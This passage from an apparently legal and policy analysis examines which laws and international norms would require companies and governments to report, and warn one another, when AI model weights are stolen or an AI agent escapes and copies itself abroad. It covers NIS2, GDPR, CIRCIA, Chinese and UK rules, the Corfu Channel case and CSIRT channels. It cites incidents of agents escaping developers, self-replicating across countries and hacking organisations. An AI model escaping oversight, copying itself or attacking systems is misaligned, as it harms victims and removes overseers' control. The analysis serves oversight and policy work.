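The EU has the clearest power to share information with other countries. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries where necessary, if they have an arrangement with the country that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Arnold and Llerena see this as a way for the United States to receive European reports.

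The power in Article 78(5) is optional, and an arrangement is hard to negotiate during an emergency. An arrangement would also be much easier to reach with the United States than with China, so the AI Office might be able to share least when a stolen model is running in China. Article 78(5) also refers to regulators, who may not be the people in C able to seize a machine. The AI Office could probably still send a basic warning containing nothing confidential, such as the address of a server that was attacking a hospital. It would need an arrangement or the developer's consent before sharing the developer's name and the details of the theft.

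## What cybersecurity and data laws require hosts and victims to report

A host or victim may have to report an incident even when the developer doesn't. Reporting duties under cybersecurity and data-protection laws depend on what happened to the computers or data, regardless of whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent. The hospital in D can therefore report a break-in without knowing which it was. But these laws do little about a stolen model that runs quietly on rented machines, because its host may have no break-in to report.

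| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 Directive | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | National CSIRT or regulator |
| EU: GDPR | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours; "without undue delay" for people at high risk | Data-protection authority; the people at risk |
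| US: CIRCIA (not in force as of November 2026) | A qualifying incident at a critical infrastructure organisation, or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | CISA |
| China: incident-reporting procedures | An incident graded "major" or worse | 1, 2 or 4 hours, depending on the organisation | Cyberspace authorities and, in some cases, police |
| UK: current rules | Serious disruption of an essential or digital service; a risky breach of personal data | 72 hours | Sector regulator or Information Commissioner |
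| UK: bill before Parliament | A significant incident, including at a data centre | 24 hours, then a fuller report in 72 hours | Regulator; data centres must also alert affected customers |

A CSIRT is a computer security incident response team, and most countries have a national one. CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

### NIS2 and GDPR

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, which include hospitals, cloud companies and data centres. Member states implement it through their own laws. Potential harm is enough to trigger a report, so the threshold is much lower than in the American AI laws.

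The 24-hour warning must indicate, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether the effects could cross a border. The 72-hour notification adds a first assessment of severity, along with any available "indicators of compromise", which are technical traces, such as network addresses and account names, that other organisations can look for in their own logs. Hugging Face's public notice in July contained none. A notification under NIS2 could have included the clues that later led to OpenAI, if Hugging Face had found them by then. But it would have gone to a CSIRT, and OpenAI might not have seen it.

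NIS2 also comes closest to requiring one country to warn another. The authority that receives the report must, where appropriate, inform the other affected member states and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, without undue delay, particularly when the incident concerns two or more member states. This duty doesn't extend to countries outside the EU.

Even inside the EU, the word "affected" could be read too narrowly. Suppose the hospital is in Spain and the server attacking it is in Poland. A Spanish official might decide that Poland is not affected because nobody there has been harmed, although only the Polish authorities can seize the server. It is more sensible to count Poland as affected, since the incident concerns both countries.

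A cloud company or data centre operator reports to the EU member state where it makes most of its cybersecurity decisions, which may not be where the machines are. If a company run from Dublin has a data centre in Finland, it reports to the Irish authorities, and Finland depends on them to pass the report on. A cloud company from outside the EU that sells services there must appoint a representative in a member state and report to that state.

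These companies must also register their network address ranges with the national authorities, which should help officials trace an address in a victim's logs. ENISA keeps a central register of the companies, but member states don't have to send it the address ranges. The EU also has no single portal for incident reports, as Legiscope's *NIS2 Incident Reporting* points out, so a company needs to work out in advance which country's law and reporting system apply.

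GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, separately requires an organisation that decides how personal data is used to tell the data-protection authority about a breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people concerned, "without undue delay" according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A host that only stores the data must alert its customer, who then makes the report.

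An agent that copied a hospital's patient records would clearly trigger GDPR's duty to report a breach, but one that only used the hospital's server to attack someone else might not. Models can memorise personal data from their training text, so the theft of a model's weights could conceivably also count as a breach. The developer would probably answer that nobody is likely to extract the data, so GDPR is a weak basis for expecting it to report the theft.

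One break-in can therefore require separate reports to different authorities. In early 2026, the EU was negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to streamline reporting under GDPR, NIS2 and other laws, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

### The United States

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022, but its reporting duties depend on a rule that CISA has to write. CISA proposed one in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version. The rule had been under review at the White House since 1 October and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Hugging Face therefore did not have to report to CISA in July, whether or not the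 final rule covers companies like it.

Much of the delay comes from disagreement over how many companies and incidents the rule should cover. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes objections that the proposal would bring CISA too many reports of minor incidents and collect sensitive information from victims. CISA held more public meetings in June, and *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) suggests they may hint at how the agency might change the rule. A narrower rule could leave out some of the companies whose machines an escaped agent is likely to use.

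Every American state also requires companies to tell residents when someone takes certain kinds of personal data, such as bank details. California and New York require companies to do this within 30 days. These laws help people protect their accounts, but 30 days is too slow for anyone trying to stop an agent.

### China

China's deadlines are the shortest. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* is an English translation of rules that took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to organisations that own, manage or provide services through networks in China. The deadline depends on the type of organisation, and officials have deadlines of their own for passing serious reports upwards:

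| Organisation | First report | Officials' deadline for telling the national agency |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | 1 hour | Half an hour, for the two most serious grades |
| Bodies under central government | 2 hours | 1 hour, for the more serious incidents |
| Everyone else | 4 hours | 1 hour |

An ordinary company's report should therefore reach the national cyberspace agency within five hours of the company learning about the incident. If the company can't establish the cause or likely effects in time, it may first report only the basics, such as which systems are involved and how it has responded, and send the rest within 24 hours. It must submit a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident.

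The procedures require reports only for incidents in the top three grades of severity. A December 2023 draft of the grading guidelines, *网络安全事件分级指南*, gives examples of the top grade, such as a leak of more than 100 million people's personal data or direct losses of at least 100 million yuan (roughly $14 million).

These procedures could also apply to a theft of weights from a Chinese developer, which China's generative-AI measures don't cover. Their definition of an incident includes harm to data that adversely affects the country, society or economy, and the draft guidelines put some thefts of "important data" in the top grade. A leading model's weights might well count as important data. The reports would go to Chinese authorities, and the procedures don't require those authorities to tell another country.

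### The United Kingdom

UK rules from 2018 give operators of essential services and larger digital companies, including cloud providers, 72 hours to report incidents that seriously affect their services. The UK's version of GDPR sets the same deadline for reporting personal data breaches.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would shorten the first reporting deadline to 24 hours. It would also extend the rules to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' computer systems, and designated critical suppliers (Shelby, 2026, *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*). Mondaq's *UK to Update Cyber Security Regime With Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* adds that data centres would have to alert customers whom a significant incident might affect. A developer could first learn from such an alert that someone has accessed model weights it stores in a rented data centre.

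The bill was still going through Parliament on 28 November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The government plans to phase in the duties after the bill passes and to consult on the thresholds, according to MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026).

In July, members of Parliament complained that the UK cyber bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). On 19 October, the government proposed an amendment meant to help it understand how AI security incidents happen, leaving the details to later regulations. In a critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the new clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. If that reading is right,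 British officials could demand records from an American developer after an attack on a British hospital, though they might struggle to enforce the demand abroad.

The government also proposed to limit international information sharing under the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* lists the permitted partners as Switzerland, the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the four countries in Palisade's chain of copies, the proposal would allow sharing with Canada, the United States and Finland but not India.

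### When the thief is a paying customer

If a thief rents machines in C, pays the bill on time and runs stolen weights on them, the host's services work normally and its other customers' data is safe. Under NIS2, an incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The theft compromised the confidentiality of the weights, but on the developer's systems, before the file reached the host. The host has to report only incidents with a significant impact on its own services, so it has nothing to report under NIS2. It has no personal-data breach to report under GDPR either.

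Even if the host finds out what its customer is running, it can close the account, lose the evidence and tell nobody without breaking any of the laws in the table.

| Situation | Host's duty under NIS2 | Who else may have to report |
|---|---|---|
| A paying customer runs stolen weights | None | Possibly the developer, over the original theft |
| The same customer uses the model to attack a hospital | Probably none | The hospital |
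| An agent takes over a customer's account | Only if the effect on the host's services is significant | The customer |
| A copy breaks into the host's own machines | Likely, if it could cause severe disruption | Customers whose data it reached |

The developer may be the victim in the first case, but NIS2 doesn't necessarily apply to it. AI developers are not a listed sector, and a company that sells access to a model doesn't clearly meet the definition of a cloud service, which covers renting out computing resources. The EU's Code of Practice for AI developers is still more likely than NIS2 to lead to a report.

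Under NIS2, any organisation, including one outside the directive's scope, can voluntarily report a significant incident, cyber threat or near miss to a CSIRT or regulator. The authorities must handle the report under the normal procedure, though they may deal with mandatory reports first. A host that became suspicious of a customer could make such a report, and an American developer that had traced its stolen weights to a data centre in Germany could do so without waiting for its own government to act.

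Legislators could close most of the gap by requiring a host to report once it has good reason to believe that a customer is running a model without the developer's consent. The host would not have to inspect what its customers run. The duty would usually begin when a developer contacted the host with evidence. It should include preserving the machine's records.

### A break-in at 09:00 on a Monday

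Suppose a medium-sized company in Munich sells cloud software, and many of its customers are people in the United States. It keeps their names, passwords and bank details on its own servers in Germany. At 09:00 on a Monday, an AI agent that has escaped from a developer in California gets into those servers and starts copying the records.

The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident, so the table below shows two versions. In one, the company notices at once. In the other, it notices after 60 hours, at 21:00 on Wednesday, which is about the longest that Hugging Face could have taken in July.

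| Who must tell whom | Noticed Monday 09:00 | Noticed Wednesday 21:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Company sends a first warning to the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity office | Tuesday 09:00 | Thursday 21:00 |
| BSI sends the company its first feedback, where possible | Wednesday 09:00 | Friday 21:00 |
| Company sends the BSI a fuller notification | Thursday 09:00 | Saturday 21:00 |
| Company tells the data-protection authority | Thursday 09:00 | Saturday 21:00 |
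| BSI tells other affected EU countries and ENISA | Without undue delay | Without undue delay |
| Company tells its customers, under GDPR | Without undue delay | Without undue delay |
| Company tells customers in California and New York, under state law | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Company sends the BSI a final report | A month after the notification | A month after the notification |
| Anyone tells the developer | No deadline | No deadline |
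| Anyone tells the US government | No deadline | No deadline |

In the slower version, the German authorities may not learn of the break-in for three and a half days, and may not receive the technical traces until five and a half days after it. If the servers had been in Shanghai and the incident had been serious enough, the first report would have been due at 01:00 on Thursday, 20 hours before the German one.

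The reports to the BSI and the data-protection authority don't have to reach the United States, the developer's home country. The letters to customers do, and some US states also require a copy to be sent to the attorney general. But these letters list the data the intruder took and the ways people can protect themselves, and don't normally include the server names or account details that a developer could match with its logs. They also don't go to the California office that handles AI incidents. If the developer were in China, even the letters would not reach its home country.

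The company in Munich could therefore file every report on time without the developer learning of the break-in. To close this gap, the BSI or the company would have to voluntarily share the technical traces abroad or publish them.

### Why a company might not report

Some companies keep quiet for fear of lawsuits. Under NIS2, "the mere act of notification" does not increase a company's liability. This helps, but customers can still sue the company over weak security, and regulators can still fine it. In the United States, a 2015 law protects companies that share cyber threat information with each other and the government. That law is temporary, and in November 2026 associations of infrastructure companies asked Congress to renew it for ten years, according to Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*.

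In China, a company that takes proper precautions, reports an incident on time and limits the damage may receive a reduced penalty or none. If a late, false or incomplete report causes significant harm, both the company and the responsible individuals face heavier penalties. These rules give companies a strong reason to report quickly, but employees facing personal punishment may be tempted to make an incident look too small to report.

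Companies also worry about what regulators will do with the information. CISA can protect voluntary reports from public disclosure, as Mascellino notes, but this doesn't help a company that mainly wants to hide its weaknesses from the government. A host may also have promised its customers confidentiality. China's procedures partly address this problem by requiring companies' contracts with outside security and maintenance firms to include a duty to report incidents. A cloud contract could similarly allow the host to tell a developer or CSIRT about suspected stolen weights.

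Official secrecy can also block a report. NIS2 doesn't require anyone to supply information whose disclosure would harm a member state's essential security interests, and China has separate procedures for incidents involving state secrets. If an AI agent broke into a defence contractor, the contractor's government might have good reasons to keep the details from the developer's home state.

Incidents often go unreported, though, because nobody has noticed them. For the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July, no deadline based on awareness could begin until Anthropic contacted them. A developer that contacts victims promptly can therefore start their legal reporting deadlines, even if the developer has no duty to report.

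A victim that does notice may not realise that the intruder is an AI agent, and the reporting form may not have a question about it. Victims filling in CISA's new form, introduced in November 2026, state whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), hacking techniques or an insider. An escaped agent would probably appear under hacking, alongside thousands of human intruders.

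In February 2026, the British opposition spokesman Ben Spencer proposed that reports under the UK bill should mention machine-learning systems (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). The amendment covered only types of failure new to the sector, so a second similar escape might not have counted. A better form would have every victim state whether it suspects an AI agent and why, allow "don't know" as an answer, and include a request for the technical traces whatever the answer.

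## Whether states owe each other a warning

Outside the EU, AI and cybersecurity reporting laws rarely require authorities to notify other countries, and no treaty appears to expressly require one government to warn another about an AI model. A lawyer would have to derive the duty from older rules about dangers that start in one state and cause harm in another. Those rules support a fairly good argument that a government must warn other countries when it knows that computers on its territory are about to cause them serious harm. They support a much weaker argument that a government must tell another country that stolen model weights are running there, although that country needs the warning most.

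### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The explosions killed 44 sailors and injured 42. In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5, according to the court's own summary, and ordered compensation.

In the Corfu Channel case, the judges never found out who laid the mines. Britain said two Yugoslav ships working with Albania had laid them, but its evidence fell short of the certainty the judges required for such a serious charge. They instead held Albania liable for failing to tell shipping in general about the minefield and to warn the approaching warships. They based this duty to warn on considerations of humanity, the freedom of shipping, and every state's duty not to knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another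 state's rights.

An Albanian lookout reported the ships at about 13:00, and the first mine exploded shortly before 15:00. The judges accepted that if someone had laid the mines the night before, there might have been no time for a general notice to shipping. But almost two hours was enough to warn those ships. By the same reasoning, if C's government knows that a server there is about to attack the hospital in D, it should warn D at once, even if it can't yet say which model is on the server or who else is at risk.

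Proving that C knew would be much harder. The Court refused to presume that a state knows about everything that happens on its territory. It let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, because a victim usually can't investigate inside another country, but that evidence had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. Britain had strong evidence. Albania watched the channel closely and had fired towards foreign ships. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and the nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore. When the Court's experts sent an unlit boat past on a moonless night, observers at a lookout post saw and heard it.

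Governments have no such lookout posts over data centres. In Palisade's experiment, a copy needed about 54 minutes to reach each new country, and on a rented machine it would look much like any other customer's work. D could rarely prove that C knew about the copy, but D can ask. The Court said that a state can't answer such a request simply by saying it didn't know, and may have to explain what it did to find out.

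The judgment has some weaknesses as a precedent for AI. Albania's own lawyer conceded that Albania would be responsible if it had known in time, so the judges did not need to argue for the duty at length. *Corfu Channel Case*, a commentary on the judgment, notes that the Soviet judge, Krylov, dissented on this point. The appeal to humanity would apply easily to an attack on a hospital's ventilators, but not to the theft of four code repositories from Hugging Face.

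The judges also ruled unanimously that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty when it swept the channel for mines three weeks later without permission. D therefore takes a legal risk if it breaks into the server in C to shut down the model, and it would be safer to ask C to do it.

### The 2001 articles on hazardous activities

Chemical plants and nuclear reactors are lawful but can harm people across a border. The International Law Commission (2001), a body of legal experts that develops international law for the UN, wrote 19 articles for activities of this kind. In an emergency, Article 17 requires the state where the activity takes place to notify any state likely to be affected "without delay and by the most expeditious means", and to share all the relevant information it has. According to the commentary, "without delay" means as soon as the state learns of the emergency.

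Testing an AI agent's hacking skills is also lawful and can cause harm abroad. The articles cover activities that are likely to cause significant harm or have a small chance of causing a disaster. "Significant" means more than detectable, but the harm doesn't have to be serious. The Commission judges the risk by what a properly informed observer would have known, so after July 2026 a government could hardly claim that an escape was unforeseeable.

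The main obstacle is that the harm must result from the activity's "physical consequences". The Commission added this condition to exclude the effects of monetary and economic policies, and it wanted the harm to follow from the activity "in response to a natural law". Copying patient records would fit this condition very poorly. One could argue that signals in a cable are physical, as is a ventilator that stops, but that reading would cover almost any online activity and defeat the condition's purpose.

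The commentary gives the example of a weapons store, which creates a risk of accidental explosion. Storing the weapons does not by itself lead to their use in war, because someone has to decide to use them. An escaped agent resembles the accidental explosion, since nobody decided that it should attack the hospital. Stolen weights are more like weapons that someone chooses to fire. If the articles apply to AI at all, they fit an escape or a self-copying model better than a theft.

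The articles aren't a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). But the Commission based Article 17 on a convention about shared rivers, and it lists similar duties in agreements on oil spills, nuclear accidents and other dangers. D's lawyers could argue that so many similar duties point to a general rule. A's lawyers would reply that states wrote a new agreement for each danger because they did not think a general rule already covered it. A's lawyers probably have the better argument here, because an AI model running outside its developer's control is so unlike an oil spill.

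### Due diligence and the UN cyber norms

In international law, due diligence is the duty to make a reasonable effort to stop one's territory from being used to harm other states. The effort doesn't have to succeed. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international lawyers invited by a NATO-accredited research centre, concludes that due diligence requires a state to take feasible steps to end a cyber operation from its territory if the operation affects another state's rights and has serious adverse consequences for that state. The duty covers operations by private hackers as well as governments, and it applies if the state knew or should have known about the operation.

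The manual's rule is about ending an operation, and a warning is only one way to help do that. If C can shut down the server in five minutes, it has arguably done its duty without telling D anything, even though the intruder's programs may still be on the hospital's machines. A warning is more clearly necessary when C can't find or stop the server in time.

The UN's voluntary norms deal more directly with messages between governments. In 2015, a UN group of governmental experts agreed on 11 norms, and the General Assembly called on states to be guided by them. One is that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts committed with information technology. Another is that states should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack.

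A successor group explained in 2021 how the norm on territory should work. The affected state should notify the state the activity is coming from, which should acknowledge the message and help establish the facts. Acknowledging the message does not mean agreeing with it, and the group did not expect states to monitor everything on their networks. Because the victim's government sends the first message, this process works for a hospital that has noticed an attack but not for victims that are unaware of one, such as the two organisations that learned of their break-ins from Anthropic.

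| Source | Which government should act | Harm required | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel judgment | The one that knows of a danger on its territory | A breach of another state's rights; lives were at risk in that case | On Britain and Albania; lawyers widely cite its principle as general law |
| 2001 articles | The one where the hazardous activity takes place | Significant, and physical | No |
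| *Tallinn Manual 2.0* | The one whose territory the attacker uses | Serious | No, although its authors meant to describe existing law |
| UN norm on territory | The one that knowingly allows the use | A wrongful act under international law | No |
| UN norm on requests for help | The one that receives the request | An attack on critical infrastructure | No |

Governments disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have said it does. The UK, Israel and New Zealand have said they see no established rule of this kind, and the United States has not accepted one. The US position is important here because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies.

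Sceptics argue, in part, that states chose to make the norm on territory voluntary, which would be odd if it were already law. Supporters answer that the Corfu judges referred to "every State's obligation" and made no exception for new technology. The two sides disagree over whether a general rule covers a new field automatically or only after states have applied it there. The supporters have the more natural reading of the judgment, since nobody thinks states need a separate rule for each new kind of mine. But until an international court decides, a government that wants to stay silent can cite several respected allies who share the sceptics' view.

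### Testing the rules on stolen, self-copied and escaped models

Nearly all these arguments depend on which territory the danger comes from, and that differs between the three situations.

| Situation | Where the danger comes from | Warning with the best legal support | Warning with little support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights run in C and attack D | C | C to D | A to C |
| A model in A copies itself to C | A during the break-in, then C | A to C during the break-in; C to D afterwards | A to C about a copy on a lawfully rented machine |
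| An escaped agent runs in A and attacks D through a server in C | A, and C as a relay | A to D; A to C if the agent broke into the server | C to D, if C sees only relayed traffic |

After a theft, A's territory is no longer the source of the danger. Under the Corfu principle, C has the duty to warn D, but C probably doesn't know that it has a stolen model. A may know, but it has no clear duty to tell C. Even if A was at fault for failing to prevent the theft of such a dangerous file, it doesn't follow that A must report the theft to C.

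A voluntary warning from A would change C's legal position. Once C has credible information about the machine, it can no longer plead ignorance, and if the model then attacks the hospital in D, C's silence looks much more like Albania's. A therefore has a good legal reason to warn C even if no law requires it. If C's government is the thief, the warning doesn't change C's position, because C already knows about the machine.

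When a model copies itself from state A to state C, A is the source of the danger while the model is breaking into a machine in C. If A's government learns of the break-in while it is happening, it should warn C. The main weakness of this argument is the level of harm, since one hijacked server may not count as serious, even if the copy could do much worse later. The 2001 articles deal with this better because they cover a small chance of disaster, but they apply only if a court accepts that the harm is physical.

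When a model escapes, state A, where its commands originate, has the clearest duty to warn others. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that the weights in the Hugging Face incident kept running on OpenAI's infrastructure. If any of the four unnamed cloud regions was abroad, the agents' commands were going from the United States to another country. State C, which relays the commands, would also have some responsibility, but only if it knew what was happening and could do something useful.

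The United States probably did not break any such duty in July. Nothing published suggests that American officials knew about OpenAI's role before the company announced it, about a week after the intrusion ended. A prompt warning could still have helped foreign victims check their systems, but the harm known so far would probably not count as serious.

Bouke lists another incident that may have crossed a border more clearly, in which a model reached a government statistics portal. The September press report he cites is about an Australian Medicare portal and describes growing doubts that an OpenAI agent hacked it. Even if one did, reading a statistics site would fall well below the *Tallinn Manual*'s threshold. Australia would therefore have a weak legal claim to a warning from the United States, though it would have excellent reason to want one.

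Bouke also found that most reports of incidents during evaluations omit the date of detection. In the Corfu case, responsibility depended partly on a gap of less than two hours. Without detection dates, D can't show that anyone in A knew early enough to warn it.

### When a developer's conduct counts as the state's

International law usually holds states responsible for their own conduct. The International Law Commission adopted 59 articles on state responsibility in 2001, according to the Council of Europe. They make a state responsible for the conduct of its own agencies, the conduct of private parties acting on its instructions or under its direction or control, and conduct it later adopts as its own. Regulating a developer or buying its products doesn't make a state responsible for what the developer does. Nothing public suggests that the US government directed the agents that OpenAI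 and Anthropic were testing, so those escapes were not acts of the United States under these articles.

The incident at the UK's AI Security Institute is different, because the institute is part of the British government. According to Bouke, a model acted against real people and organisations during the institute's tests. If any of them were abroad, the conduct was Britain's own, and its doubts about due diligence would not help it. Britain also couldn't claim that it had no control over the agent, because its officials chose to run the test. It might still argue that a minor intrusion doesn't violate international law at all.

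A state's duty to warn, however, mostly doesn't depend on whether the harmful act is attributable to that state. Albania was liable although nobody proved that it had laid the mines or asked anyone else to. The International Law Commission notes that after a fire at a warehouse of Sandoz, a private company, polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged its own failure to regulate the industry carefully enough. Similarly, state A can be at fault for staying silent about a private developer's agent.

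Attribution does affect what A owes besides a warning. If the attack is A's own act and breaks international law, A must stop it and repair the damage. If a private company is responsible, A may owe compensation only for the harm that a warning or proper supervision would have prevented.

The more practical difference is what the government knows. A company's knowledge isn't automatically its government's, so OpenAI's discovery on 20 July did not mean that the United States knew. A report to California's emergency office probably would mean that, because international law treats a state government as part of the country. California's law doesn't require the office to pass the report on, so the United States could then owe another country a warning about an incident that no federal official has heard of.

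A government that requires no reports will know less and so will rarely owe a warning, which gives governments a reason not to require reports. The *Alabama* case, which arose from warships that the Confederacy obtained from Britain during the American Civil War, offers an answer to this problem. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care that governments ordinarily take in their own affairs. The United States, which brought the claim, argued for a stricter standard. The tribunal objected to Britain's definition because a neutral country also had to amend its laws when they were insufficient. The ruling concerned neutrality in war, but it suggests asking whether legislators who removed silent thefts of weights from the reporting laws left those laws insufficient.

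### Proposals for an express duty

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the Hugging Face incident in September 2026. Bouke describes it as calling for the kind of incident reporting that aviation and medicine already use. Panel member Qinghua Lu said in the panel's announcement that existing safeguards may not be enough and need adapting for AI. The announcement also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, but it doesn't propose that governments warn each other. The panel's 40 members are independent experts and can't make commitments for any state.

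The comparison with aviation could support a stronger proposal. International Civil Aviation Organization rules require the country where an aircraft crashes to promptly notify several others, including those where the aircraft was registered, designed and built. A similar rule for AI would require C or D to tell A, the developer's home state, which neither did in July. The rule would also need to require A to tell C when a model is stolen.

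Tucker and colleagues object that the panel's brief sidelines corporate liability, which they consider a proven remedy. Liability might make developers more careful, but it mostly works after the harm is done, and fear of a lawsuit could make a company slower to admit that its agent was responsible.

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He hopes countries will agree to it in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks, and use for good. Under the second aim, governments and the public should hear about the risks, and developers should be "quick to report incidents". The announcement does not say that a government receiving a report must pass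 it on to other governments. It names no other country that supports the proposal.

A binding duty to warn may be difficult to get through the G20. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that every member, including China and Russia, backed an American framework in September. The text published by the G20 Information Centre describes the framework's objectives as voluntary. At the G20 summit in November 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had called for a Global Compact on AI, with "responsible and auditable" AI systems. According to the Deccan Herald, this conflicted with the position of the United States, which had rejected centralised international control of AI. A duty to warn would not need a central authority, so the United States could accept one without changing that position. The channel it agreed with China in September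 suggests it is willing to exchange warnings on its own terms.

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, comes fairly close to requiring a warning. Its parties must exchange relevant information, "as appropriate", about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A warning about a model attacking a hospital might qualify, but the convention sets no deadline, and a government can decide that sharing isn't appropriate. The convention binds only the states that ratify it.

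Researchers have published more ambitious drafts. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposed an agreement that would limit the training of powerful models and monitor large groups of AI chips. This monitoring could make it easier to find a stolen copy of a model. But the agreement would require states to accept far more than a duty to warn, so it is unlikely to establish that duty soon.

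Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Those standards could include a first version of a duty between states, under which a government that learns of a model running or acting without permission on computers in another country will tell that country's government without delay. Such a standard would be voluntary at first, like the UN cyber norms, but it would cover stolen weights, which the Corfu principle largely does not, and governments would not have to wait for serious harm before giving warning.

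## Government channels that could carry the warning

Governments warn each other every day about hacked servers, stolen data and malicious software, through computer security teams, police forces and foreign ministries. Most of these channels predate concern about escaped AI models, but several could carry a warning about one. The channels differ mainly in which countries belong, whether anyone has to reply, and whether the person who replies can do anything about the machine running the model.

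### National CSIRTs and FIRST

The most direct route is a call or email from one national CSIRT to another. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025) lists the countries that have such a team. The United States, China and Russia each have one, as do 96% of European countries, but only 59% of African countries and 43% of those in Oceania do.

These teams routinely exchange network addresses and other technical traces, which are most of what a first warning needs. They also handle many messages, so a warning about an AI model would have to stand out. China Daily (2022) reports that China's national team, CNCERT, worked with foreign partners on more than ten thousand cross-border incidents in the first half of 2022, or about 55 a day.

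National teams don't have to reply to requests from other countries. Dominioni and Hinkel, who interviewed staff from 12 national teams, warn that a team may answer a foreign request only when the incident is spreading to its own users. If stolen weights are running quietly in country C and nobody there has been hurt, C's team may see no reason to hurry. Mistrust between governments, language barriers and staff turnover also make cooperation harder.

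Government channels can be fast when the people using them already know each other. At a UN meeting in July 2026, Tonga's delegate said that existing relationships had brought rapid help after an attack on the country's health system the year before (United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*).

The closest thing to a global network solely for national CSIRTs is the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association with more than 820 member teams in over 110 countries, according to SecurityBrief's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). The American agency CISA is a member, and CNCERT describes itself as one. It is unclear whether Russia's national team can use the network today. FIRST suspended the Russian security company Kaspersky in March 2022, as Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership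 suspension* (2022) confirms. Companies such as Google also belong, so a government team may be able to reach a cloud company's security staff directly.

Regional drills suggest that technical contacts can continue despite political disputes. TWCERT/CC, a Taiwanese response team, reports that it joined teams from China, Japan, India and Australia in an Asia-Pacific exercise on 26 August (TWCERT/CC, 2026). They practised responding to a break-in through remote-management software. TWCERT/CC also reports that another drill in the series covered threats that use generative AI. That second drill should help staff recognise an AI-assisted attack, but it probably won't help them decide whether a file on a rented machine is a stolen model.

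They also have no agreed scale for judging how urgent an AI warning is. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. A duty officer in C can assess a report that a server is attacking a hospital, but would probably need outside help if the report were only that the server holds a dangerous model.

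### The two EU networks

Under the EU's NIS2 directive, member states' computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) exchange technical information through the CSIRTs network. A second network, EU-CyCLONe, links the authorities that manage large cyber crises and keeps political leaders informed. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the daily operations of both, according to its *New Cyber Blueprint to Scale Up the EU Cybersecurity Crisis Management*. The United States, China and Russia belong to neither network, but NIS2 allows member states' CSIRTs to exchange information with teams outside the EU.

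On 10 and 11 June 2026, about 5,000 experts practised responding to cyberattacks on rail and maritime networks. The European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026) calls this the first EU-wide test of a 2025 plan that sets out who does what in a crisis. Cyprus led EU-CyCLONe during the exercise, according to the Digital Security Authority's *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026).

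Member states are still mainly responsible for dealing with incidents, as a Council of the EU document notes. Neither network can order a host in Finland to stop a machine. EU-CyCLONe would be useful if copies of a model were disrupting services in several member states at once, but a single server running stolen weights would be far too small an incident for it.

### Police contacts

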